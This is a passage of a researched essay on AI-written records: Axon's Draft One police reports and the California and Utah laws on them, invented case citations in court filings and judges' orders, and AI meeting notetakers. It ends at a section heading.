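When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft five minutes later, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the incident type, the charge severity and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate notes to add to the draft. A language model then writes the narrative, by default in the officer's first person.

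Draft One does not process the video. A silent shove or a knife on a kitchen table gets into the draft only if someone mentions it, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them. This gives the software more information, but it also makes the transcript less reliable for checking the draft. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", the transcript will support a sentence about the man reaching, although it proves only that the officer said so, and the video might show him scratching his leg.

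Where the audio lacks something, the software leaves a bracketed gap marked INSERT. The officer edits the text, with the transcript alongside, and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it. Departments can turn on further checks, but an officer could get past most of them without comparing the draft with the recording:

| Check | How it works | How to get past it |
|---|---|---|
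| Bracketed gaps | The software blocks submission while any remain | Delete them |
| Planted errors (optional) | The software inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy ring of trained squirrels, and blocks submission until they are gone | Skim for nonsense |
| Minimum edits (optional) | The officer must change 10 to 40 per cent of the words | Delete or move words, since both count |
| Blocked incidents | By default, no drafts for felonies or arrests, though departments can allow them | Enter a different type of incident, which the log would reveal |
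| Typed name | The officer signs before copying or submitting the text | Copy up to half of the draft in short pieces first |

The planted errors are much easier to spot than the ones doctors missed in Biro's experiment. Because the software does not release a report until every planted error is gone, it could in principle insert believable ones, such as a wrong street name. Officers would then have to check the recording, which would take up some of the time that departments bought the product to save.

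### Why it matters who wrote a sentence

Suppose an officer tells a man that his girlfriend says he pushed her. The man says "yeah" to show that he is listening, and Draft One writes "he confirmed that he had pushed her". The officer, who was watching the girlfriend at that moment, signs the report without changing the line. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has asked whether the software might misinterpret a "yeah" in this way.

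A prosecutor may read a police report the morning after an arrest when deciding whether to charge the suspect, and a judge may read it when deciding whether to release him. Police reports play a critical role in both decisions, according to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524* (2025). Prosecutors in federal court generally can't use a police report as evidence against a defendant at trial, but most defendants never have a trial. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson writes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that the American system relies on plea bargaining for more than 95 per cent of cases. In many minor cases, the report is also the basis for sentencing and for sending people back to jail for breaking probation.

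If the man does go to trial, the officer may have forgotten the conversation by then. A witness whose memory fails can read a document and then testify from whatever memory it revives. The defence lawyer can inspect the report and ask about it, but both the lawyer and the officer may be unable to tell whether the officer remembers hearing a confession or only reading about one in the report.

The officer adopted the sentence by signing the report, but anyone deciding what went wrong still needs to know whether the officer or the software wrote it. An officer who invented a confession has lied, which can end a career, while an officer who overlooked the software's misreading has been careless. EFF warned that a dishonest officer could blame the AI. If the draft wasn't saved, an honest officer can't prove that the software wrote the false line.

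### What Axon kept, and what it keeps now

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on police reports, emails, contracts, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One kept no record of which words were the AI's. Officers who used another company's records system copied the text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but did not include the draft or the edits.

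Some departments could not identify which reports had been drafted with AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which put a disclosure at the bottom of each such report, searched for "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon tracked which reports had used Draft One, and exported the data for one Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

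Axon had been open about discarding the drafts. At a roundtable, its senior product manager for generative AI said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon executive compared the software to a word processor, since officers don't have to save every version of a report they type. Axon also discarded drafts for privacy reasons, because doing so prevented copies of reports from building up outside a department's own records system.

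The word-processor comparison is fair for the officer's later edits, which are one person's changes of mind, but it fits the first draft less well. EFF argued that two parties produce a Draft One report, and that the version Axon sends to the officer is therefore a separate record. In the example above, that version would show that the confession was in the text before the officer edited it.

In response to new legislation, Axon has since added a feature, announced for December 2025, that lets departments keep the original draft as the software wrote it, without the officer's later edits. The feature is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies first. Axon's current guide also describes a report on Draft One use across a whole department, which EFF had not found in the earlier documentation.

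Axon does not store the notes that officers type or dictate before the software writes the draft, although the log records that they supplied some. If a saved draft contains "he confirmed that he had pushed her", the software might have interpreted "yeah" that way, or an officer might have entered a note that read "admitted it". A reviewer could learn from the recording that the man confessed to nothing, but couldn't tell from the saved draft whether the officer or the software made the mistake.

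### How a draft can alter an officer's memory

Axon's standard acknowledgement has officers confirm that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". By then they have read the software's version, which may have changed what they recall.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, some participants read an accurate AI-generated report and others read one containing false details, and then all took memory tests. The false details significantly impaired participants' memory of the incident and influenced how they saw it, especially among participants who identified strongly with the police.

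These participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer was there, and first-hand experience might make a memory harder to distort. But an officer may attend several similar calls in one shift, and the draft is written in the officer's own voice, both of which might make distortion easier. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

The researchers also tested two safeguards: deliberately looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. The journal abstract describes them as largely effective, while a conference abstract by Spearing and colleagues refers to "partial protection". Both descriptions support watching the footage. By default, however, a new user role in Axon's system can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't view the video unless the department grants that permission separately.

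Footage itself also affects memory, as Farber (2024) discusses in a law review article on whether officers should watch their recordings before giving an account. What people have already heard can affect what they see, which Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) call "biased viewing" in *Believing is Seeing*. They studied how an officer's false account affects people's memory of an incident they have watched on camera. An officer who reads "he confirmed" in the draft and then replays the clip may hear the "yeah" as a confession.

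As a precaution, officers should record what they remember before they see the draft. Draft One already invites them to add notes at that point, so this would add little work. But the software discards the notes, and they would help a court only if the department kept them.

### What California's law requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and departments had to comply from January 2026. The public defenders' association sponsored the bill, and its director, Kate Chatfield, said that too often "police narratives become the default truth", even when they contain errors (Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*). The state's police chiefs and the Peace Officers Research Association of California opposed it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires every police agency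 to have a policy on AI-drafted reports and sets the following rules.

**Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". In July 2025 the bill required this disclosure on each page. The final law also allows agencies to put it in the body of the text, so a prosecutor who receives a two-page extract from a long report might not see it. The same wording applies whether the software wrote almost the entire report or a single paragraph.

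The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". This is a stronger assurance than Axon's standard statement, which covers only what the officer believes and remembers. Officers can't always guarantee that the facts are correct, because much of a police report consists of what other people told them.

SB 524 requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. Summaries of the law disagree about which drafts must be kept. The law firm LCW, in *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), advised public employers that they must keep all drafts and log who made edits. An AI-written summary from the legislation tracker BillTrack50 mentions only the first draft but describes a fuller audit trail than the final law requires.

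The enacted text requires only the first draft to be kept, and defines it as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, a copy of the law checked in August 2026, has the same definition. Confusion on this point may come from earlier versions of the bill. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as introduced, had different rules on retention and the audit trail, and referred to "draft, interim, or final" reports.

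Keeping only the AI's first draft shows how the signed report differs from it, but not who made each change. If an officer adds notes and has the software write a second draft, the law does not clearly require the agency to keep that draft. Without it, a sentence the AI added in the second draft would look like the officer's own.

The agency must keep an audit trail of who used the AI and which video or audio went into the report. A defence lawyer can then find the recording needed to show that the man's "yeah" was not a confession. The law does not mention typed notes.

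**Status of drafts.** An AI draft is not the officer's statement. This rule is sensible because the officer never adopted the draft. Without it, a lawyer could treat every correction as a change of story, for example by claiming that an officer who deleted a confession from the draft had first reported it and then withdrawn it. SB 524 requires agencies to keep drafts but does not specify when they must hand them over. A prosecutor might argue that the duty to disclose witnesses' statements does not cover the draft, because it is nobody's statement. The defence could reply that the draft is evidence of how reliable the signed report is.

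A vendor such as Axon may not share, sell or otherwise use an agency's information except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. It may access the data to troubleshoot, reduce bias, improve accuracy or carry out "system refinement", which could cover a lot of product development.

The law applies to systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It does not clearly cover an officer who types rough notes into a general chatbot and pastes the answer into a report. It also sets no penalty and does not bar courts from considering a report that breaks the rules, so enforcement will depend largely on defence lawyers, auditors and police chiefs.

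### Utah's lighter rules

Utah's SB 180, passed earlier in 2025, requires a disclaimer on any report that generative AI wrote in whole or in part, and officers must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. EFF considers California's law stronger because it also requires agencies to keep the first draft and restricts what vendors can do with the data. In Utah, the man accused of pushing his girlfriend would learn from the disclaimer that AI had helped write the report, but not which sentences to question.

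Police leaders can compare the two approaches in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), by the research organisation CNA. The report describes Utah as focusing on what happens before an agency buys an AI system, with requirements to limit data collection and hold vendors to account.

A bill introduced in the Utah Legislature in 2026 would require agencies to publish their AI policies and how they use certain software settings. Because the most important checks in products like Draft One are optional, residents could learn from these disclosures whether their police allow AI drafts for felonies and whether officers have to edit the drafts at all.

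### Whether officers save time

In a survey by Nuance, which sells dictation software to police, 89 per cent of officers said paperwork limited the time they could spend in the community. Vendors including Axon and Truleo have claimed time savings of 80 to 90 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Axon's figure of 82 per cent came from officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, who estimated their own savings.

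*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of the claim. The trial assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The department's records system logged when officers opened and submitted each of 755 reports. The researchers published their plan before collecting data, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

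The researchers found no significant difference in how long reports took with Draft One. The main estimate was a saving of about 30 minutes, but it is nearly useless because some reports stayed open for many hours, which pushed the standard error to 40 minutes. An analysis that reduced the influence of those reports put the saving at 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly a fifth less time to a fifth more. When the researchers left out the longest 5 per cent of reports, officers with Draft One took about three minutes longer on average, with an interval from four minutes faster to ten minutes slower. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

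The trial's results are therefore consistent with a modest saving, but not with one close to 82 per cent. The researchers suggest that writing the narrative is too small a part of the job for the software to save much time. Officers also have to enter every witness, suspect and piece of property into separate fields, and many already use templates for common incidents. A better language model would not remove that work. However, the trial covered only one department and a 2024 version of the software built on GPT-4. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after their own three-month trial because it did not save time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025).

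### Whether the reports are accurate

AI drafting may have benefits besides speed. Adams and colleagues noted that it might improve grammar and consistency, and that supervisors might then send fewer reports back. An internal Axon study found better terminology and coherence, with similar completeness and objectivity.

A later experiment by Adams et al. tested the claim about quality. Ninety-two experienced supervisors evaluated 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which were AI-assisted. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, 20 of the reports were. The supervisors approved about 22 per cent of reports in each group, so rejections did not fall as hoped. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038) and slightly lower on the other five measures.

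That result needs some caution because the study used six measures. If they are independent, the chance that at least one would cross the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck is about 26 per cent. All six pointed the same way, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on everything. A clearer finding is that the supervisors did no better than chance at telling which reports had used AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from audio, but approved them just as often.

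The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that the software can make things up, because a language model infers what is likely as well as transcribing. The committee cited a doctor's testimony about an AI-drafted medical note. A patient with HIV had mentioned pine needles in their yard, and the software described the patient as an intravenous drug user. Some police officers deny that such errors can occur. Detective Jason Lucas of Oklahoma City said that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard; it's not creating evidence", but the false statement in the medical note was also based on words that had been spoken.

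Techdirt's *Axon stories* includes the most widely reported error in an AI-drafted police report. In January 2026, police in Heber City, Utah, had to explain why their software had written that an officer turned into a frog. That error was harmless because any reader would catch it, but nobody could catch a false "he confirmed" just by reading the report. Until Axon began keeping drafts, an investigator who did find such an error could rarely trace it to the software. The shortage of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that these errors are rare.

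Hertfordshire Constabulary, a British police force, piloted AI for a more sensitive task, turning recorded interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The statements were harder to read than the ones officers wrote, according to The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, which also discusses fabrications. A witness statement is supposed to give the victim's own account, so rewording a sentence can do damage even if the result is roughly correct.

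Some prosecutors have refused AI-assisted police reports without waiting for better evidence. The office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative produced with AI's help. It said it did not fear the technology and hoped such reports would soon become reliable. The ban protects defendants only if officers admit to using the software. If experienced supervisors can't recognise an AI-assisted report, a prosecutor probably can't either. A refusal like King County's therefore works best alongside a disclosure law.

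### Compliance since January 2026

When Newsom signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply because it did not keep the first draft. Departments would have to save drafts themselves, persuade Axon to change Draft One, or stop using it. Draft One can now keep first drafts through Axon's retention feature, but each department has to switch the feature on.

A department can set the software to delete drafts along with the footage they came from. If the department keeps reports longer than footage, it will accidentally violate the law by using this setting, because the software will delete drafts that the law requires the department to keep. Axon warns departments with such policies not to use the setting and to keep all drafts indefinitely instead.

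The San Diego Police Department (2025) issued an order in December to comply with the law. According to the order, a department must have a policy whether or not it uses AI, so having one is little indication of what the department does in practice. The order also describes the disclosure as appearing on every page, which is stricter than the law's final text and prevents extracted pages from losing the disclosure.

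Policies and software settings show that departments can comply, but not whether officers do. EFF has said it will monitor compliance, and it has reason to. According to Ferguson, police in Lafayette and Fort Collins had deliberately turned off Draft One's disclosure defaults, and some police chiefs did not know which of their reports AI had drafted. An auditor could now match Axon's list of all the drafts officers requested in a given month to the corresponding reports, and check that each report has its label and first draft. This would miss reports drafted with a different program.

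## Invented citations in court filings and judges' orders

A false line in a police report is a mistake about what happened, and the accused can answer it with witnesses or a recording. Lawyers' briefs also contain claims about what the law is, which lawyers support by citing earlier court decisions by name, volume and page. Judges assess these claims by reading the decisions, which they may be bound to follow, rather than by hearing witnesses. The rules on hearsay and machine output don't apply to such claims.

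When a judge relies on a court decision that doesn't exist, the error can spread to later cases, whereas the damage from false evidence usually stays within one case. The judge's order is genuine, so a lawyer can cite it later, and anyone who looks it up will find a real judge's name and docket number. But court decisions are mostly public, so an opponent can expose an invented one without needing anything from the person who cited it. A patient disputing an AI scribe's note, by contrast, may need a recording that the clinic has deleted.

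### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court cases involving invented citations in April 2025. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives a figure of 2,292 for the same month.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, lists court decisions rather than filings. It includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. It leaves out allegations that no court endorsed, except for some about judges' own decisions. A case is therefore listed only if someone noticed the error, a court wrote about it and Charlotin heard of it.

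More cases could mean that more people use AI, that judges check more carefully or that more readers send Charlotin examples. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings prepared with AI, which the database does not record. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June the database held about 720 American federal cases and 340 state ones. Yet most American lawsuits are in state courts, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The federal count is probably higher because federal filings are all in one online system, which makes mistakes easier to find, rather than because federal lawyers are that much more careless.

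The count also depends on which cases qualify. In the same week of June, the research service Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspect citations, and its rival Westlaw had them on 797. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of UK cases reached 100 in October, but it includes both suspected and confirmed cases (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

New cases have fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. That is plausible, but he may not have found all the recent cases yet, and courts may write less about a mistake that no longer surprises them. He told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were many more cases than the 206 he had then found, but he now thinks there are not that many "all things considered". Both views could be right if the true number is several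 times his count but still a tiny share of all filings.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed a two-year time limit. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

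In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Kevin Castel reconstructed Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that the time limit for suing had been paused, and it produced general statements without any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and it invented them. He worded each of these requests as if such cases existed.

Schwartz had no right to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief on 1 March under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of the missing ones. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it.

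The court also searched, could not find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April he submitted excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. The main one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and page reference that belonged to other cases, and it cited other decisions that did not exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, after Castel threatened sanctions.

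Either lawyer could have prevented this with a few minutes' work. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. Avianca's lawyers caught the error because they needed to answer the cases. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge Castel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author. He punished bad faith more than the original mistake, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had confessed in March or April.

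The lawyers never asked to withdraw the brief. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* to his ruling as an example, with a do-not-cite watermark. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both imported its text anyway and turned the citations inside it into links. Within days they replaced the text with an image of the document, which people can read but software can't easily link. Even the lawyers Schwartz and his firm hired to defend them listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, but soon corrected it.

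### A divorce order in Georgia

Unlike Castel, a trial judge in Georgia relied on invented cases. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from her husband, Sufyan Esaam. He filed for divorce in Georgia in 2022 and notified her by publication, which the law allows only if a spouse has searched diligently and can't find the other. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the divorce, saying he had not searched properly.

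The appeal court's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) describes how the fake cases spread. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited them in a written response to Shahid's request. Two of them then appeared in the order rejecting that request. Lynch seems to have drafted the order herself. American judges often have one side's lawyer draft an order, which the judge then signs, much as a doctor signs a scribe's note. Judge Watkins suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order.

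Lynch could have caught the error when she wrote the response, and the trial judge could have caught it before signing the order. Shahid's side also had a chance, because Lynch's response cited the cases before the order did. Shahid's side pointed out the problem only on appeal, which required the court's permission.

Shahid also had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law, and without a transcript they can't review the judge's findings of fact. Watkins held that Shahid had rebutted the presumption by showing that neither case cited in the order existed. Horizon's defendants also faced a presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence they needed to rebut it, while Shahid needed only a law library to check the citations.

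Lynch's appeal brief did not respond to the accusation. Eleven of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant, including one that supported a request for legal fees. The court imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500, vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. A vacated order has no legal force but still exists, and anyone who finds this one can read in the appeal court's opinion why the court vacated it.

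### Two withdrawn federal orders

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued faulty orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, explained in a letter that a law student interning for him had used ChatGPT for research in a securities case against CorMedix. Neals had forbidden this, but only orally. Someone posted an early draft to the docket on 30 June, before the usual checks.

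On 22 July CorMedix's lawyers wrote to the court. According to a summary of their letter by Senator Grassley (2025), who investigated, they said the opinion quoted the defendants as saying things they denied saying, quoted passages that were not in the cited decisions, and misstated the outcomes of some cases. None of these complaints was about a nonexistent case, so checking that the cited cases existed would not have exposed the errors. Neals removed the opinion and noted the removal on the docket. In a footnote to his final opinion, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he did not mention that AI was involved.

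Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, described a similar failure in a teachers' union's lawsuit against state officials. A clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to draft a temporary restraining order from public documents in the case, and the court posted the unreviewed draft on 20 July. The court replaced the order on 23 July, after the officials' lawyers asked for a correction. Between them, the two judges' orders misquoted state law and referred to people who were not in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

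Wingate refused to put the faulty order back on the docket. The clerk's office keeps a copy, and another is an exhibit to a later motion. In an order of 1 August, Wingate had called the mistakes "clerical". He said he meant unchecked information, not errors in the core reasoning.

In both courts, the ordinary review could have caught the errors, but the drafts did not go through it. The defendants' lawyers found the errors. Losing parties have good reason to read an order closely, but some orders have no such reader. The other side may have agreed to the order, be unable to afford a lawyer, or, like Shahid in 2022, not know that the case exists.

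### Finding a case and reading it

The non-profit Free Law Project makes it easy to check that a case exists. It runs a free search page for single citations and a tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. The user still has to compare the case names, because the page reference for *Varghese* led to a real but unrelated case. A missing case might also be real but unpublished, which is what Schwartz told himself.

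To confirm that a case supports an argument, someone has to read the decision, not just look it up. They have to find the relevant passage, work out whether the court decided the point or only mentioned it, and check that no later court has overturned the decision. At half an hour per case, checking the 15 citations in Lynch's brief would have taken most of a working day.

Citing a real authority for something it does not support is a common error. When *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) used Charlotin's database, 933 of the 2,203 matters in it involved this error. Some of those matters also involved fake cases. Avianca's lawyers had complained of both errors.

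Checking that a cited case exists can give false comfort, because a brief can still misstate what a real case decided. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which opponents accused a Delaware lawyer of inventing quotations from real cases. The lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. The court imposed a personal penalty of $2,500 on the lawyer, who chaired the firm's subcommittee on AI.

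AI can help check citations, but it is not yet reliable. Demir gave ten models passages from American court opinions with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and asked them to choose the right holding from a list or answer "none of these". The right holding was missing from the list in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. In those questions, the six text-generating models chose a wrong holding 38 to 86 per cent of the time. The most cautious model, which returns probabilities instead of text, did so 30 per cent of the time, but it also wrongly answered "none of these" in 26 per cent of the questions where the right holding was listed.

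Demir used mostly inexpensive models at low reasoning settings and gave them only the passage that cited the case, not the case itself. Checking a citation is easier with the full decision. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which compares claims with a source document, scored 79.5 per cent on a standard test, matching the best published result. The score is the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. If legal claims were equally hard, it would misjudge about three citations in a 15-citation brief. The test texts were mostly news, meetings and answers to questions, so its accuracy on court decisions could be higher or lower.

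### What courts now require

Federal courts could already punish Schwartz under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. The duty continues if they later defend the filing. Castel held that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'".

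Newer rules specify what filers must check. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". In September, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed that a human check the authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Under that wording, a lawyer who does not realise that a research tool uses generative AI might skip the check.

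The duty of candour is a professional rule against misleading courts. New York's version, which Castel quoted, forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law, so a lawyer who trusted a chatbot can reply that they didn't know. Castel could find bad faith because Schwartz and LoDuca had ignored so many warnings, but a lawyer who makes the same mistake once and apologises has a better defence. According to Demir, the State Bar of California has proposed that the duty require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Failing to check would then be a breach, whatever the lawyer believed.

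The meaning of "accurate" is less clear. A lawyer could argue that a citation is accurate if the name and page are right, even if the case decided the opposite of what the filing claims. A Texas proposal avoids some of this doubt because signers would vouch for the holdings of the cases they cite as well as the citations and quotations. California's change would also bind only lawyers, and people without a lawyer account for about 60 per cent of the American cases in Charlotin's database. A free lookup tool may help them more than a professional rule.

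Penalties vary widely. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). Nobody knows how well these penalties deter invented citations. In late 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) did not systematically track such incidents nationally.

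The same office had issued interim guidance for judges and their staff in July 2025. It recommends that they independently verify all AI output, not delegate decisions to AI, and consider whether to disclose its use, and it reminds them that they are accountable for the result. The courts declined to give the guidance to reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, so litigants could not easily tell what to expect. California requires its state courts to adopt their own generative AI policies that address fabrications.

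Neals has put his ban in writing, but it has to allow ordinary research tools because many now contain AI that users can't turn off. Under Wingate's new procedure, a second clerk reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. The judge can then check that each case exists and what it decided, without anyone having to spot the use of AI.

### Delete, replace or mark

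Both judges removed their faulty orders because they feared that someone, perhaps a person without a lawyer, would cite them. That concern was sensible, but Neals's opinion had been public for three weeks, and a court can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

| What the court does | A reader who opens the docket | A reader who already has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the order | Can't rely on the false text, or learn what was wrong with it | Can't confirm that the copy was ever genuine |
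| Replaces it | Gets the correct text | May seem to have misquoted the court |
| Keeps it with a mark | Can compare the two versions, but might miss the mark | Can confirm that the court issued the order and withdrew it |

Wingate and Neals both left notes on the docket, which is much better than changing an order without notice. Wingate pointed out that no policy required a court to mark a substantively altered opinion, so another judge could leave less of a record. Castel had warned that fake opinions might tempt people to defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt that it is genuine. That excuse becomes more believable if real orders can disappear from public view.

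*Varghese* is some evidence that marking works. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 250 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, as a warning to lawyers. But *Varghese* is also the most famous fake case in American law, and readers would depend much more on a label to recognize a faulty order they had never heard of.

The research services' labels are not yet suited to judges' own errors. Westlaw's standard notice describes unverified citations as "not attributable to the Court". That is right for *Mata*, where a judge quoted a lawyer's invented citations, but it would be false for the Georgia divorce order, where the judge relied on invented citations. Lexis is introducing a more neutral notice and explanations of the kind of error in each citation. Both services preserve the record by leaving the suspect citations in the text, but try not to link them to anything.

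Courts could do the same with their own withdrawn orders by keeping them on the docket, marked "withdrawn" on every page, with the reason and a link to the replacement. A notice only on the first page would be lost when someone copies an extract, as can happen with police reports under California's disclosure law. The court could also write to anyone who had already relied on the order, as Castel made the lawyers write to the judges whose names they had used. Lexis and Westlaw already track which later decisions cite each case, so the court could find in minutes which other courts had cited the order.

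## AI meeting notes and company minutes

Boards meet in private, so their minutes may later be the only evidence of what the directors decided. Software now helps write many of these records. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* cites a 2025 survey by Fellow.ai, a meeting software vendor, in which three out of four professionals used an AI notetaker at work. The article also reports that some corporate lawyers now remove the notetakers before a meeting starts, because a transcript can become evidence in a lawsuit.

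Suppose the finance director of an American packaging company tells the board, "If we lose the cereal order, we'd probably have to close the night shift." The chair suggests coming back to it next month, and nobody votes. The AI notetaker's summary reads, "The board agreed to close the night shift."

### Four records of one meeting

Faegre Drinker's *Permission to Record* (2025), a law firm's guide, distinguishes a recording, a transcript of the whole recording, and a summary of the transcript's main points. Minutes are a separate document, which the board approves.

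| Record | What it keeps | What it loses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Audible words and tone of voice | Misses remarks away from the microphone and, without video, nods and shaken heads |
| Transcript | The words, in searchable form | Loses tone; can mishear terms and confuse speakers |
| AI summary | Main points and a list of actions | Can drop "if" and "probably", or report a proposal as a decision |
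| Approved minutes | Decisions, main reasons, votes against | Leave out most of the debate on purpose; add the board's endorsement |

Like an AI scribe, a notetaker can confuse speakers. If it attributed the finance director's worry about costs to the chair, the worry would read more like a ruling. A summary can also favour whoever talks most or sits nearest the microphone, according to *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by two professional bodies, AICD and Governance Institute of Australia. Some companies also give the software the board papers, and it may then follow management's recommendation and miss the directors' objections. If the papers for 12 January had recommended closing the night shift, the software could have used them to record a decision that nobody made.

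Many boards make decisions in ways that are hard to distinguish from conversation. *Minutes of directors' meetings*, by the barristers Hogan-Doran and Gration (2025), quotes an Australian judge, himself a former company secretary, on chairs who end a discussion with "I think we are all agreed on that". The judge called this dangerous without some formality, because each director has to support the proposal, oppose it or abstain. A human minute-taker who is unsure can ask the chair whether that was a vote, but an AI notetaker that only listens will record either a decision or a discussion without checking.

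Minutes also require someone to decide what matters. Another judge, whom Hogan-Doran and Gration quote, thought the minutes of one company's meeting should have recorded that a director knocked a Mrs Hermann unconscious, but saw no need to minute the arrival of Santa Claus and some elves at a conference. Directors sometimes argue for a view they don't hold to test it. The joint statement advises leaving such remarks out, since people may stop making them if they expect to see them in writing.

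A transcript is therefore a different kind of record from minutes, and more detail does not make it a better one. Foley & Lardner's *AI Meeting Tools* warns that regulators and opponents may treat AI records as more authoritative than the formal minutes. They would often be right to rely on an AI record for what the finance director said, but a single careful line written by someone who was there is a better record of the board's decision than a summary that turns "probably" into "agreed". None of these guides measures how often such errors happen, so a company can't use them to estimate the error rate for its own board.

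### What the chair's signature does

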